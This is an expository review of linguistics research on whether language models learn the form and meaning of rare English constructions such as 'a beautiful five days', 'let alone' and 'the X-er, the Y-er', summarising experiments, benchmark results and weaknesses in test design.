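| Version | Change for GPT-3 | Change for people |
|---|---|---|
| "five beautiful days" | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| "a five beautiful days" | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| "beautiful five days" | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| "a beautiful five day" | −0.72 | −0.35 |
| "a five days" | −0.87 | −0.35 |

People and GPT-3 both rated the unusual pattern as highly as the ordinary one and all four broken versions lower. People rated the broken versions about equally low, while GPT-3 penalized two of them only mildly.

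Mahowald then varied the adjectives and nouns in 12,960 sentences and collected 3,420 human ratings. GPT-3 and the human raters agreed on the main restrictions. Nearly any suitable adjective works with units of time and distance, adjectives like "beautiful" are worse with objects and works of art, and colour adjectives are worst of all. GPT-3 also matched linguists' observations about verbs, preferring a singular verb after distances ("a mere five miles is") and a plural one after people.

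People showed no clear preference between "a beautiful mere five days" and "a mere beautiful five days", and GPT-3 slightly preferred the second. The linguists had claimed that the first is better, so they may have been wrong on this point. Without the human ratings, a tester would have marked GPT-3 wrong for breaking a rule that ordinary speakers don't seem to follow. GPT-3 also gave strangely high ratings to numbers like 1,429, but there were no human ratings to compare them with.

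The experiment could not show how GPT-3 had learned the pattern. The model's training text was so large that it may have contained thousands of examples, including many of the exact phrases in the test.

### Training without the construction

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used controlled rearing to study how a model learns the pattern. In this method, researchers remove chosen sentences from a text collection and train models on the altered versions. They started from the 100-million-word collection of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on about as much text as a child hears or reads. Using a search program, they found 2,448 sentences with the pattern, about 0.02 per cent of the total, and replaced them with the same amount of other text. They then trained new models from scratch, three for each condition.

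The test had 2,027 sentences containing phrases like "a beautiful five days". People had rated each sentence above 7 out of 10, and none of the phrases occurred in the training text. A model got a sentence right only if it scored the sentence above all four broken versions on SLOR, which corrects for length and word frequency.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained on the full collection | about 70% |
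| Trained with every detected instance removed | 47% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on vastly more text | 83% |
| Program that counts sequences of four words | 0% |

A model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one highest 20 per cent of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, which would be right if the four comparisons were independent, but all four involve the same correct sentence. The 47 per cent reached by models that had never, or almost never, seen the construction is still well above 20 per cent.

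The search may have missed some instances, since it found 17 out of 18 in a hand-checked sample. To simulate missed instances, the researchers replaced 300 of the real ones with a scrambled order such as "a five beautiful days". The models hardly got better at the scrambled order, so a few hundred missed instances probably don't explain the result.

They also replaced every instance of the construction with an invented word order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37 per cent on the invented order and 43 per cent on the real one, even though they had seen only the invented order. Something else in English must make the real pattern easier to learn.

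#### Which other patterns helped

Misra and Mahowald tested several candidates by removing each from the training text, along with all the "beautiful five days" sentences, and measuring how much the SLOR of the correct test sentences fell.

| Also removed | Sentences affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The" and similar words in the same pattern ("the beautiful five days") | 15,781 | almost none |
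| "A" with a plural noun ("a few days") | 55,373 | large |
| Plural amounts treated as one thing ("six months is a long time") | 62,744 | large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | 571,874 | large |
| Random sentences, as a control | 571,874 | small |

Treating amounts as singular is the most interesting of these, because the construction does something similar when it treats five days as one stretch of time. Removing such phrases made unseen instances of the construction about 36.5 per cent less likely on average. The result for adjectives after "a" has a less interesting explanation. In the full collection, "a" comes before an adjective about 15 times as often as before a number, and even the four-word counting program was sensitive to that. Removing the related patterns mattered much less when the models did see the construction itself.

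This experiment measured the probability of the correct sentences, not how often the model gave them a higher probability than the broken ones, so it doesn't show how much of the 47 per cent comes from each pattern. The result fits the constructionist idea of a network in which related patterns support one another. Misra and Mahowald point out that it also fits generative theories in which speakers derive rare structures from common ones.

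They then split the real instances into two halves of 1,224. One half had varied adjectives, numbers and nouns, and the other repeated the same few. Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new instances, although variety in the numbers alone made little difference. This matches Bybee's claim that patterns that occur with many different words spread more easily to new words.

#### Looking inside the model

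If rare patterns borrow from common ones, the borrowing might be visible in a model's internal activity. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of models trained under limits like those on a child, describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Boguraev and colleagues on Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. The experiment used sentences in which a word at the front belongs to a gap later on, as "what" does in "What did the rabbit nibble?" The method looks for the part of the model's internal activity that tracks the gap, copies it from one sentence into another, and checks whether the model's prediction changes accordingly.

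Boguraev and colleagues found evidence that seven such constructions share a representation. Transfer tended to go from common constructions, like questions, to rare ones, like "Shrimp Moishe won't eat". The copying also worked better when both sentences had living subjects or both had lifeless ones. A rule that ignored the words should transfer equally well whether or not the subjects matched, so the representation is not fully abstract. Unlike a probe, this method changes the model's activity and observes the effect, so it gives better evidence that the model uses the representation it finds.

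### How strongly the words depend on one another

The tests so far compare whole sentences. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, measured how strongly a construction ties its words together. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook that works like BERT. For "It was so big that it fell over", the procedure is:

1. Hide "so" and record the probability of every word that could fill the gap. The probability of "so" itself is its global affinity, a measure of how strongly the whole sentence calls for it.
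2. Hide "that" as well, and record the probabilities for the first gap again.
3. Measure how far the probabilities have moved. This is the local affinity between "so" and "that".
4. Repeat for every pair of words, which gives a grid for the whole sentence.

Step 3 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

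which is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "so" 95 per cent and "very" 5 per cent when it can see "that", and 20 and 80 per cent when it can't. The divergence is then about 0.48, so "so" depends heavily on "that".

"Very" can replace "so" in "I was so certain that I saw you", but not in "It was so big that it fell over". A model that can tell the two patterns apart should expect "so" more strongly in the second. Rozner and colleagues measured this expectation as global affinity and found that a cut-off of 0.78 sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly (98.2 per cent). They chose the cut-off after seeing the data, but nearly any value between 0.6 and 0.9 works. Some of the apparent errors were wrong labels in the original dataset.

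In a sentence like "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", only the second "that" introduces the result of the excitement. In all 31 sentences of this type, "so" was tied most strongly to the correct "that".

The method also works on slots with no fixed words. In "The better your distribution, the more constructions it will encode", other comparatives could replace "better" and "more", but ordinary adjectives could not. In 98 of 99 cases where the researchers hid such a word, at least 99 per cent of RoBERTa's likely guesses were comparatives. To test the pattern in "day after day", they generated sentences with 100 randomly chosen nouns. RoBERTa generally predicted that the second noun would match the first with "upon" and "after", and less so with "by" and "to", which speakers also extend less freely to new nouns.

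High affinity doesn't prove that there is a construction, though. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hardware" and "hammer" have a strong tie only because hardware stores sell hammers. A construction can also be present when affinity is low. In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", the tie between "band" and the name is very weak, because the model can still predict the name from "concert" when "band" is hidden. Affinity is therefore more useful for checking a construction that linguists have already described than for discovering new ones.

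#### Human-scale models

RoBERTa learned from about 30 billion words, while children probably encounter fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, ran the same tests on eight models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge, trained on 10 or 100 million words. The table shows the winner, GPT-BERT, next to RoBERTa:

| Test | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | RoBERTa, about 30 billion words |
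|---|---|---|---|
| Telling "so big that it fell over" from look-alikes* | 85.2 | 93.5 | 99.4 |
| "alone" in "let alone" | 53.2 | 94.2 | 99.6 |
| "less" in "much less" | 2.6 | 52.2 | 99.1 |
| "way" in "We made our way home" | 32.1 | 62.8 | 84.8 |
| "at" in "He kicked at the ball" | 10.7 | 19.1 | 43.4 |
| Comparatives in "the X-er, the Y-er" | 96.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Matching nouns in "X upon X", for new phrases | 17.7 | 81.3 | 94.4 |
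| Telling figurative from literal uses of idioms* | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.2 |

Rows with an asterisk give the percentage chance that a random true instance scores higher than a random false one, so guessing would score 50. The other rows give the average probability of the right word or kind of word.

GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, did well on most of these constructions, including on noun phrases that its training text did not contain. Other models trained on the same amount of text did much worse, and one gave "alone" an average probability of only 3.5 per cent, so a model's design and training matter as well as the number of words. Low scores for "at" do not clearly show failure, since "He kicked the ball" and "He kicked over the ball" are also good English.

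Rozner and colleagues suggest that "much less" is harder to learn than "let alone" because it also appears in plain comparisons. GPT-BERT's training text contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, but only about 100 of the 765 are instances of the construction.

### Moving, negating and joining the parts

A model could predict "alone" after "let" just by remembering the phrase. A stricter test changes the sentence around the phrase in ways that "and" allows but "let alone" does not. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on models they trained on the BabyLM text, in which "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times. They made five changes to sentences like "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate", two of which are also acceptable with "let alone".

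For each change, they measured how much the SLOR fell and compared this with the fall for the same change in a sentence with "and". An item counted as correct if the fall was at least as large with "let alone" as with "and" in both colour orders, so guessing gives 25 per cent. A good model should score near 100 per cent on the forbidden changes and near 25 per cent on the allowed ones.

| Change | Allowed with "let alone"? | All training text | Without "let alone" and three related phrases | Without any sentence containing "let" |
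|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining full clauses: "… let alone I couldn't lift the red crate" | no | 88.1 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Moving: "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift" | no | 96.5 | 93.7 | 5.9 |
| Removing "not": "I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" | no | 98.6 | 91.9 | 71.8 |
| Joining verb phrases: "… let alone lift the red crate" | yes | 31.1 | 39.8 | 4.1 |
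| Leaving out the verb: "… let alone you the red crate" | yes | 37.5 | 58.1 | 0.0 |

The scores in the first column are impressive for so few examples. More surprisingly, they stay high when the training data contain no "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" or "never mind". Scivetti and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learn the restrictions indirectly, as with "a beautiful five days".

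There are reasons to be cautious about this reading. On clause joining, models that had never seen the construction did better than models that had, which is odd if the test measures knowledge of it. The models also wrongly penalised leaving out the verb 58 per cent of the time. A model that has never seen "let alone" used to join things may rate it below "and" in many positions, including some where it belongs. The test with "not" also has a problem, because models that had seen neither "let" nor "alone" still scored 63 per cent. The researchers suspect that "and" is slightly unusual after a negative, where speakers often use "or".

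In their 2026 study, Scivetti and colleagues ran three similar tests on all four phrases and many more models. This time guessing would score 50 per cent. Models with only about 70 million parameters, very few by current standards, averaged around 96 per cent, as did Pythia-12b, which has about 12 billion. Some of the small models had been trained on up to two trillion tokens, however, so they did not lack training data. The test no longer separates weak models from strong ones, and some answers marked wrong may be acceptable English. "Not to mention" occurs quite freely without a negative, and Fillmore and colleagues recorded speakers using "let alone" that way.

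A model can score high on all these tests without knowing which crate is heavier. When Scivetti and colleagues tested for this knowledge in 2025, their human-scale models scored below chance.

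## Testing whether a model grasps a construction's meaning

Someone who reads "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" concludes that Emma is harder to help, and only the phrase "let alone" supports that conclusion. A model that reaches the same conclusion has learned something about the phrase's meaning as well as its form. Two studies from 2022 tested for this kind of knowledge, one by comparing models' internal representations and the other by having models complete an argument.

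### Sorting by pattern or by verb

A language model represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Words that the model treats as similar have embeddings close together, so researchers can measure similarity as a distance. In *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used these distances to repeat Bencini and Goldberg's experiment, in which people sorted 16 sentences into four groups and tended to group them by sentence pattern.

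Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the words in each sentence. A program then divided the 16 sentences into four groups by the similarity of their embeddings. The researchers counted how many sentences would have to change groups to sort them perfectly by pattern, and how many to sort them perfectly by verb. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of sentences made from templates.

A model trained on 1 million tokens sorted sentences mostly by verb. Models trained on 10 million or more sorted mostly by pattern, and the tendency grew with the amount of text. Learners of English also move toward sorting by pattern as they improve. The parallel is weaker in other languages. The models sorted by pattern in German and Spanish too, but German speakers had sorted mainly by verb and Spanish speakers about equally by both. Li and colleagues advise against reading much into this, since they had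 only one set of sentences per language and small changes to the instructions can affect how people sort.

A bigger problem is that people were told to sort by overall meaning, whereas an embedding also reflects word order. "Chris threw Linda the pencil" and "Beth got Liz an invitation" both describe a transfer and have the same sequence of phrases, so a model with no information about transfer could still group them together.

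The same team's experiment with nonsense sentences came closer to testing meaning. It was based on a 2013 study by Matt Johnson and Adele Goldberg, in which people read sentences like "He daxed her the norp" and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. They recognised "gave" faster after a two-object sentence, which suggests that the pattern alone made them think of giving. Li and colleagues used random real words in place of invented ones and generated 5,000 sentences for each of four patterns:

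| Pattern | Nonsense sentence | Verb with a similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-object | "She traded her the epicenter" | gave |
| Resultative | "He cut it seasonal" | made |
| Caused motion | "He registered it on the diamond" | put |
| Removal | "He declined it from her" | took |

They measured how far RoBERTa's embedding of the nonsense verb was from its average embedding of each verb in the last column. For all four patterns, the matching verb was the closest. With the rarer verbs "handed", "turned", "placed" and "removed", the matching verb was always closest or second closest.

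This doesn't show that RoBERTa had learned the patterns' meanings, because a verb's embedding also contains information about the words around it. By one estimate, 87 per cent of uses of "give" have two objects. The average embedding of "gave" therefore probably reflects the two-object form as well as the idea of giving, and "traded" could be close to it for that reason alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether the model infers that somebody received something. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* also proposes checking whether a model represents "The more papers we write, the more fun we have" as similar to "When we write more papers, we have more fun", which has nearly the same meaning but a different form.

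### "The older you are, the kinder you are"

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues tested form and meaning separately for the comparative correlative, the pattern in "the more, the merrier", in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics* (2022). For form, they trained a probe to tell phrases like "The harder the two cats fight" from the same words in a different order, "The harder two fight the cats". The probe succeeded with embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On more varied sentences from the web, it was at least 80 per cent accurate when it used the models' middle or later layers.

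For meaning, they gave the models short arguments with a gap. An item of this type would be:

- The older you are, the kinder you are.
- The younger you are, the crueller you are.
- Anna is older than Ben.
- Therefore, Anna is ___ than Ben.

The model passes if it gives "kinder" a higher probability than "crueller". The line about younger people doesn't affect the answer, but it ensures both candidate words have already appeared. Weissweiler and colleagues also made versions to detect models that rely on a shortcut. In one, they swapped the first two lines, which put the right answer closer to the gap. In another, they swapped "kinder" and "crueller", which made "crueller" the right answer.

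| Model | Correct, original order (%) | Correct, first two lines swapped (%) | Result changed when the adjectives were exchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 36.9 | 67.2 | 73.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 55.7 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| DeBERTa base | 49.7 | 49.8 | 99.7 |
| DeBERTa XXL | 47.3 | 48.7 | 82.1 |

A model that used the first two lines would be right both before and after the exchange. DeBERTa base went from right to wrong, or the reverse, almost every time, so it must have been choosing the same adjective regardless of what the lines contained. BERT tended to choose whichever candidate was nearer to the gap.

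The researchers then tried to correct for such preferences. They divided each adjective's probability by its average probability in five similar contexts that lacked the information needed to answer. Suppose "crueller" gets 4 per cent in the test and 1 per cent in those contexts, while "kinder" gets 6 per cent in the test and 3 per cent in those contexts. The corrected scores are 4 and 2, so the model's answer changes from "kinder" to "crueller".

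DeBERTa XXL stayed near 50 per cent with every context tested. RoBERTa large scored between 69 and 78 per cent with contexts that compared the two people on an unrelated adjective. Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that no model was clearly above chance, which seems slightly too harsh on RoBERTa. But RoBERTa's score fell to 52 per cent on one version with another correction, so the evidence in the model's favour is weak.

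They consider three explanations for the failures. The models may have seen too few examples, though the researchers think this is unlikely because the pattern is common on the web. Text may rarely show anyone applying such a sentence to a situation. Finally, this kind of model may be unable to represent the meaning. The last explanation now looks wrong, at least as a general claim about constructional meaning, because larger models with the same basic design do well on "let alone".

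### Red and black sunglasses

Scivetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on a human-scale amount of text grasp the meaning of "let alone". The models had 97 million parameters (adjustable settings) and were trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM text. After "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", a model should prefer a follow-up in which the black pair costs more. The 16,887 items covered quantities such as height, weight, distance and price. As in the tests of form, the comparison was with "and", and a model had to be right for both colour orders. The models scored 4.9 per cent, while guessing would give 25 per cent.

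A score so far below chance suggests a consistent bias. In the published examples, the right follow-up always names the two things in the opposite order from the first sentence. A model that tends to repeat the order it has just seen would therefore be wrong with both colour orders. The paper's worked example also swaps the right and wrong follow-ups in the "and" version. If the actual calculation did the same, the comparison would have strengthened the effect of this bias instead of removing it.

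Models that had never seen "let alone" or its three relatives scored slightly higher, at 9.3 per cent, so the score evidently has little to do with exposure to the phrase. The score doesn't show that the models had learned anything about the meaning, but it is also a poor measure of how little they had learned.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 94 per cent of the items right, so the items were solvable. But its task was easier because the prompt told it to pay attention to the "let alone" construction and choose the more likely follow-up.

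### From colours to tiny rocks

In 2026, Scivetti and colleagues gave 36 models their sentences about tiny and huge rocks, with "or" as the comparison, for "let alone" and its three relatives. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows some of the results, in order of size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | "Let alone" (%) | Average of the four phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 110 million | 3 billion | 48.9 | 49.6 |
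| Ettin encoder | 150 million | 2 trillion | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| ModernBERT large | 375 million | 2 trillion | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 260 billion | 62.9 | 52.0 |
| Ettin encoder | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 260 billion | 94.4 | 86.7 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 260 billion | 98.9 | 96.5 |
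| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 73.0 | 63.9 |

ModernBERT and the Ettin encoders are recent models that, like BERT, fill in blanks. Most models below about 400 million parameters scored at chance or worse. A few models of about that size did very well, but Pythia was near chance at that size, and OLMo 2 did worse than a Pythia model with less than a quarter of its parameters and about a twentieth of its training text. Across all 36 models, the rank correlation between size and average score was 0.67 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). When the researchers analysed size and amount of training text together, only size had a reliable effect.

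The models also handled the four phrases similarly. In Pythia's training text, the words "never mind" occur about 800 times per billion tokens and "let alone" about 2,900 times, and most uses of "never mind" are not the construction. Yet the largest Pythia model scored 96.3 per cent on "never mind", almost as high as on "let alone". The scores for the four phrases also rose and fell together during training. One would expect this if learning one phrase helps with the others, as the constructionist idea of a network predicts, but the study did not test that explanation by removing any of the phrases.

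Scivetti and colleagues state that every model trained on human-scale data failed the meaning tests. However, the smallest training text among the 36 models they list has 3 billion tokens, about thirty times the size of the BabyLM text. The evidence about human-scale models comes from the flawed 2025 test and from CxMP, where such models also scored near chance. A lack of examples could explain much of their poor performance. The BabyLM text has fewer than 300 examples of "let alone", while the phrase's frequency in Pythia's training text implies that the Pythia models encountered it roughly 750,000 times.

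### Nine constructions

CxMP covers more constructions, but with less control over each one. When Oba and Sugawara had three people judge each sampled item, agreement was high overall but varied between constructions:

| Construction | Example | Intended answer | Majority chose it (%) | All three agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let alone" | "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" | Emma is harder to help | 97.3 | 66.1 |
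| Covering with "with" | "Lisa covered Emma with a coat" | Lisa provided the coat | 97.3 | 92.0 |
| "Way" pattern | "Lisa pushed her way into the room" | She was moving | 98.2 | 80.4 |
| "The X-er, the Y-er" | "The harder you work, the stronger you become" | The harder worker becomes stronger | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Attempt with "at" | "Lisa kicked at the ball" | Whether she hit it is unclear | 67.9 | 44.6 |
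| Two-object | "Lisa bought Emma a gift" | Lisa gave the gift | 100.0 | 89.3 |
| Caused motion | "Lisa pulled Emma out of the water" | Emma got moved | 97.3 | 89.3 |
| Resultative | "Lisa pushed Emma awake" | Emma became awake | 99.1 | 92.0 |
| Motion without an object | "Lisa ran into Emma" | Lisa moved | 99.1 | 85.7 |

If all three people had guessed, they would have agreed 25 per cent of the time and the majority would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The results for "at" are close to that, so a model's low score there doesn't mean much. The lower agreement on "let alone" may be because names don't suggest any scale of difficulty.

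Models trained on 10 or 100 million words scored near chance on CxMP. Oba and Sugawara report that GPT-5 interpreted most constructions accurately, though they plot its scores without listing the figures. Open models with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some constructions. The researchers conclude that even modern language models have considerable room for improvement. This conclusion is reasonable for the open models they tested, but GPT-5's results support it less well.

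In the Pythia family, the effect of model size varied by construction. Scores for "let alone" and "the X-er, the Y-er" rose substantially only in the larger models, while scores for most other constructions began to improve at around 1.4 billion parameters. Scores for the "way" pattern showed no consistent trend.

In Llama 3.1, post-training raised scores on the sentence patterns that express who did what to whom, but lowered them on "let alone" and "the X-er, the Y-er". The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models lost any understanding, because Oba and Sugawara scored them by probability, and Chen and Jumelet found that post-trained models also lose a few points on grammar when scored that way.

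### How CxMP catches shortcuts

Besides swapping the two people, CxMP's designers reversed the question. The table shows how two shortcuts would do on one set of items:

| Sentence | Question | Right answer | Always choose Gianna | Always choose the first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | Who provided it? | Gianna | right | right |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | Who provided it? | Nancy | wrong | right |
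| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | Who received it? | Nancy | wrong | wrong |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | Who received it? | Gianna | right | wrong |

Each shortcut gets half the items right, so its average score is the same as for random guessing. To tell shortcuts from guessing, Oba and Sugawara compare a model's scores before and after swapping the people, and between the two questions. On the question about who provided the receipt, a model that always chose Gianna would drop from 100 per cent to 0 after the swap. A model that always chose the first name would score 100 per cent on who provided the receipt and 0 on who received it.

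Averaging over many items mostly cancels the effect of swapping randomly chosen names, because a model's bias toward "Gianna" helps on some items and hurts on others. The comparison is more useful for nouns with typical roles, like "teacher" and "student", which showed the largest gap between the original and swapped versions.

The researchers also tracked these gaps through the training of OLMo 2. The gaps were small early in training, when the model had no consistent preference. They grew as it picked up shortcuts, then shrank as the shortcuts became less important and its answers improved. Many of the mid-sized models in the main test also did very well on one question and very badly on its reverse, as a model using a shortcut would.

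The items for "the X-er, the Y-er" have a weakness that neither comparison can detect. One item states "The harder you work, the stronger you become", says that one person works harder than another, and asks who becomes stronger. In the published templates, the right answer is the first-named person in both versions of the question, even when the names are swapped, so a model that always chose the first name would score 100 per cent. The older test by Weissweiler and colleagues is stronger here, because exchanging the adjectives in its general statements changes the right answer.

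### Why the two studies disagree about mid-sized models

On the 2026 "let alone" test, some models with around 400 million parameters scored above 90 per cent. On CxMP, scores for "let alone" improved substantially only in the larger Pythia models. The results differ partly because the two studies tested mostly different mid-sized models. The small models that did well in the first study were ModernBERT and Ettin models, which CxMP did not include. Both studies tested Pythia models, and the 410-million-parameter version averaged only 52 per cent across the four phrases in the "let alone" study.

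The scoring also makes a difference, and the same model could pass one test and fail the other on the same sentence. Take "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", with these invented surprisals for the follow-ups:

| First sentence | "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa" | "Helping Lisa is more difficult than helping Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| With "let alone" | 24 bits | 23 bits |
| With "or" in its place | 25 bits | 22 bits |

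CxMP uses only the first row. The wrong follow-up has the lower surprisal there, perhaps because it repeats the order of the names, so the model fails. Scivetti and colleagues would compare the two rows. The wrong follow-up's surprisal is lower by 3 bits after "or" but by only 1 bit after "let alone". The model passes because "let alone" shifts the difference by 2 bits in favor of the right follow-up.

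Their comparison with "or" shows whether the phrase has any effect in the right direction, while CxMP tests whether that effect is strong enough to overcome the model's other preferences. A model needs to pass CxMP's version to draw the right conclusion when reading, but the comparison with "or" is better at detecting the early stages of learning.

CxMP's names may also make the task harder because, unlike the rocks, they suggest no scale. But not every model needed a familiar scale. Scivetti and colleagues found that Pythia's 12-billion-parameter version still shifted towards the implied conclusion on reversed sentences, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", though it did somewhat better on the ordinary ones. Smaller Ettin models relied more on facts about real rocks, especially early in training.

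Nobody has yet measured how much of the difference is due to the scoring and how much to the names. Adding an "or" version to CxMP's sentences and rerunning the Pythia models would show this.

### When the words are invented

Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four of their sentence patterns with nonce words to reduce the help that models get from familiar words, and tested Llama 3.1 70B. Scores fell sharply on all four patterns but stayed slightly above chance. They fell less on the two motion patterns, which kept real prepositions like "into", so these prepositions may give the model part of the meaning.

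The researchers contrast this drop with people's behaviour, citing Kako's finding that people can infer what sort of event an invented verb describes. But Kako asked people to rate events, and nobody gave people the nonce version of CxMP, so they might also have done worse on it than on the version with real words. Invented words may also be hard for models because they have to process them as unfamiliar strings of word fragments. The result is good evidence that Llama relies heavily on vocabulary, but it doesn't show how far Llama falls short of people.

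Later models also have some trouble with invented words. In Bonial and colleagues' test with nouns like "glempkit", OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose people's preferred reading 75 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. CxMP and the 2026 "let alone" study include no model that recent. A much stronger model might well solve most of CxMP, including the patterns that Llama got wrong.

### Form before meaning

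Both 2026 studies followed models through training and found that they pass tests of form long before tests of meaning. Scivetti and colleagues examined 19 stages in the training of the largest Pythia model. Its scores on BLiMP and on the forms of "let alone" and related constructions peaked early, but its scores on meaning rose above chance only later. Oba and Sugawara found the same order in OLMo 2. The model answered about 80 per cent of BLiMP correctly after 50 billion tokens and gained only one or two points after that, while its CxMP score kept rising until the end of training, trillions of tokens later.

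Skills that improve alongside a model's grasp of meaning may be ones it needs in order to learn that meaning. Scivetti and colleagues compared the changes in scores from one stage of training to the next, which reduces the effect of everything improving over time. Gains in meaning had almost no correlation with gains in form, but a moderate correlation (0.48) with gains on the physical-relations part of EWoK, a test of world knowledge. Perhaps a model has to learn that things differ in size or weight before it can learn that "let alone" compares them. The evidence is limited, because the researchers compared only 18 changes and looked at several kinds of knowledge before singling out this one.

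Language models pass tests of a construction's form before they pass tests of its meaning. This seems to make them a poor match for human learning, since constructionists hold that people learn the two together. But the tests of form are easier. Models that have never seen "let alone" pass most of them, so an early pass may only mean that the models have learned how "and" works.

However, predicting "alone" after "let" requires having seen the phrase. A model trained on a human-scale amount of text did this reliably in tests by Rozner and colleagues, while Oba and Sugawara found that models trained on similar amounts performed near chance on tests of meaning. The delay therefore seems real, though the tests probably make it look larger than it is.

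Scivetti and colleagues suggest that children have an advantage because they learn language while pursuing goals with other people and seeing what the words describe. A child struggling with a small suitcase who hears "You can't lift that one, let alone the big one" can see which suitcase is heavier. But neither study tested children, and children may also need years to learn such a rare phrase.

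Models don't learn all of grammar early. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found that models trained on child-sized amounts of text do much of their grammatical learning within the first 10 million words. But a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65 per cent on a test of grammar that some linguists think children could not learn from what they hear. Models of this type trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever the text.

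## Testing inference from constructions that look alike

"He hammered the metal flat" is a resultative sentence and entails that the hammering made the metal flat. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same sequence of subject, verb, object and adjective, but it is a depictive sentence, and the apples were already fresh when I bought them. English speakers can tell the two apart because they know about hammers, metal and shopping. A language model that had learned only the form of the resultative and its usual meaning would wrongly infer that buying the apples made them fresh.

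Natural language inference (NLI) is a good way to catch this mistake, because a tester can state a construction's meaning in a second sentence and ask whether it follows from the first.

### Turning a construction into a test item

Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Language Comprehension in Large Language Models Using Construction Grammar*, a paper they later revised as *Beyond Memorization*, filled templates with parts of sentences taken mostly from the CoGS corpus. The templates for the resultative use the verb, the object and the adjective, so "He hammered the metal flat" gives "The hammering caused the metal to become flat", which it entails. Other constructions have their own templates:

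| First sentence | Second sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I threw the stone across the river" | "I caused the stone to move across the river by throwing it" | entailment |
| "I yawned my way back to the Narrow Neck" | "I traveled back to Narrow Neck without yawning" | contradiction |
| "I sipped at the Heineken" | "The Heineken was not the target of my sipping" | contradiction |
| "The jackhammer pounded us deaf" | "We were completely deaf before the jackhammer pounded" | contradiction |

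The main test has 435 items covering eight constructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, got 88 per cent of the items right with no examples in the prompt. On a subset of the items, o1, an OpenAI model from later that year that reasons before it answers, got 90 per cent. A co-author who labelled the items agreed with the intended answers 90 per cent of the time. The older GPT-3.5 got 60 per cent, and guessing would give about 33 per cent.

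Three solved constructional items raised GPT-4o's score to 96 per cent and GPT-3.5's to 79, while o1's stayed at 90. Three examples from a general inference dataset helped none of the models. The constructional examples may have shown the models what the constructions mean, but they also revealed the templates' wording.

With the best prompts, GPT-4o scored at least 88 per cent on every construction. It was weakest on "let alone" and "the X-er, the Y-er". In one item it got wrong, not everyone accepted a man named Beecher as a preacher, "let alone as a Man of God". GPT-4o took this to mean that people found it easier to accept him as a Man of God than as a preacher.

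### Checking the templates with free wording

Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues (2025), in *From Form to Function*, built a version of the test without using templates. One native speaker spent a year writing three sentences to pair with each of about 500 CoGS sentences, one entailed, one contradicted and one neutral. For "He nibbled at the filet, then ate ravenously", the contradicted sentence is "He took big bites of the filet, then slowed down".

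On the 391 items used for testing, GPT-4o scored 89 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 74. GPT-4o did about as well as it had with the templates and GPT-3.5 did better, so the templates do not seem to have made the main test easier. Three constructional examples again raised the scores, to 94 per cent for GPT-4o and 83 for GPT-3.5. The templates can't explain that gain, but the models may have picked up the habits of the one person who wrote all the sentences.

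Bonial and colleagues acknowledge that free wording has a different weakness. One item pairs "The 23 frantically scrambled to the rear of the sub" with "The 23 were calm at the rear of the sub". A model can get this right by comparing "frantically" with "calm", without noticing that anyone moved. The high scores therefore show that GPT-4o has little trouble with sentences containing these constructions in an ordinary inference task, but they are weaker evidence that it understands the constructions.

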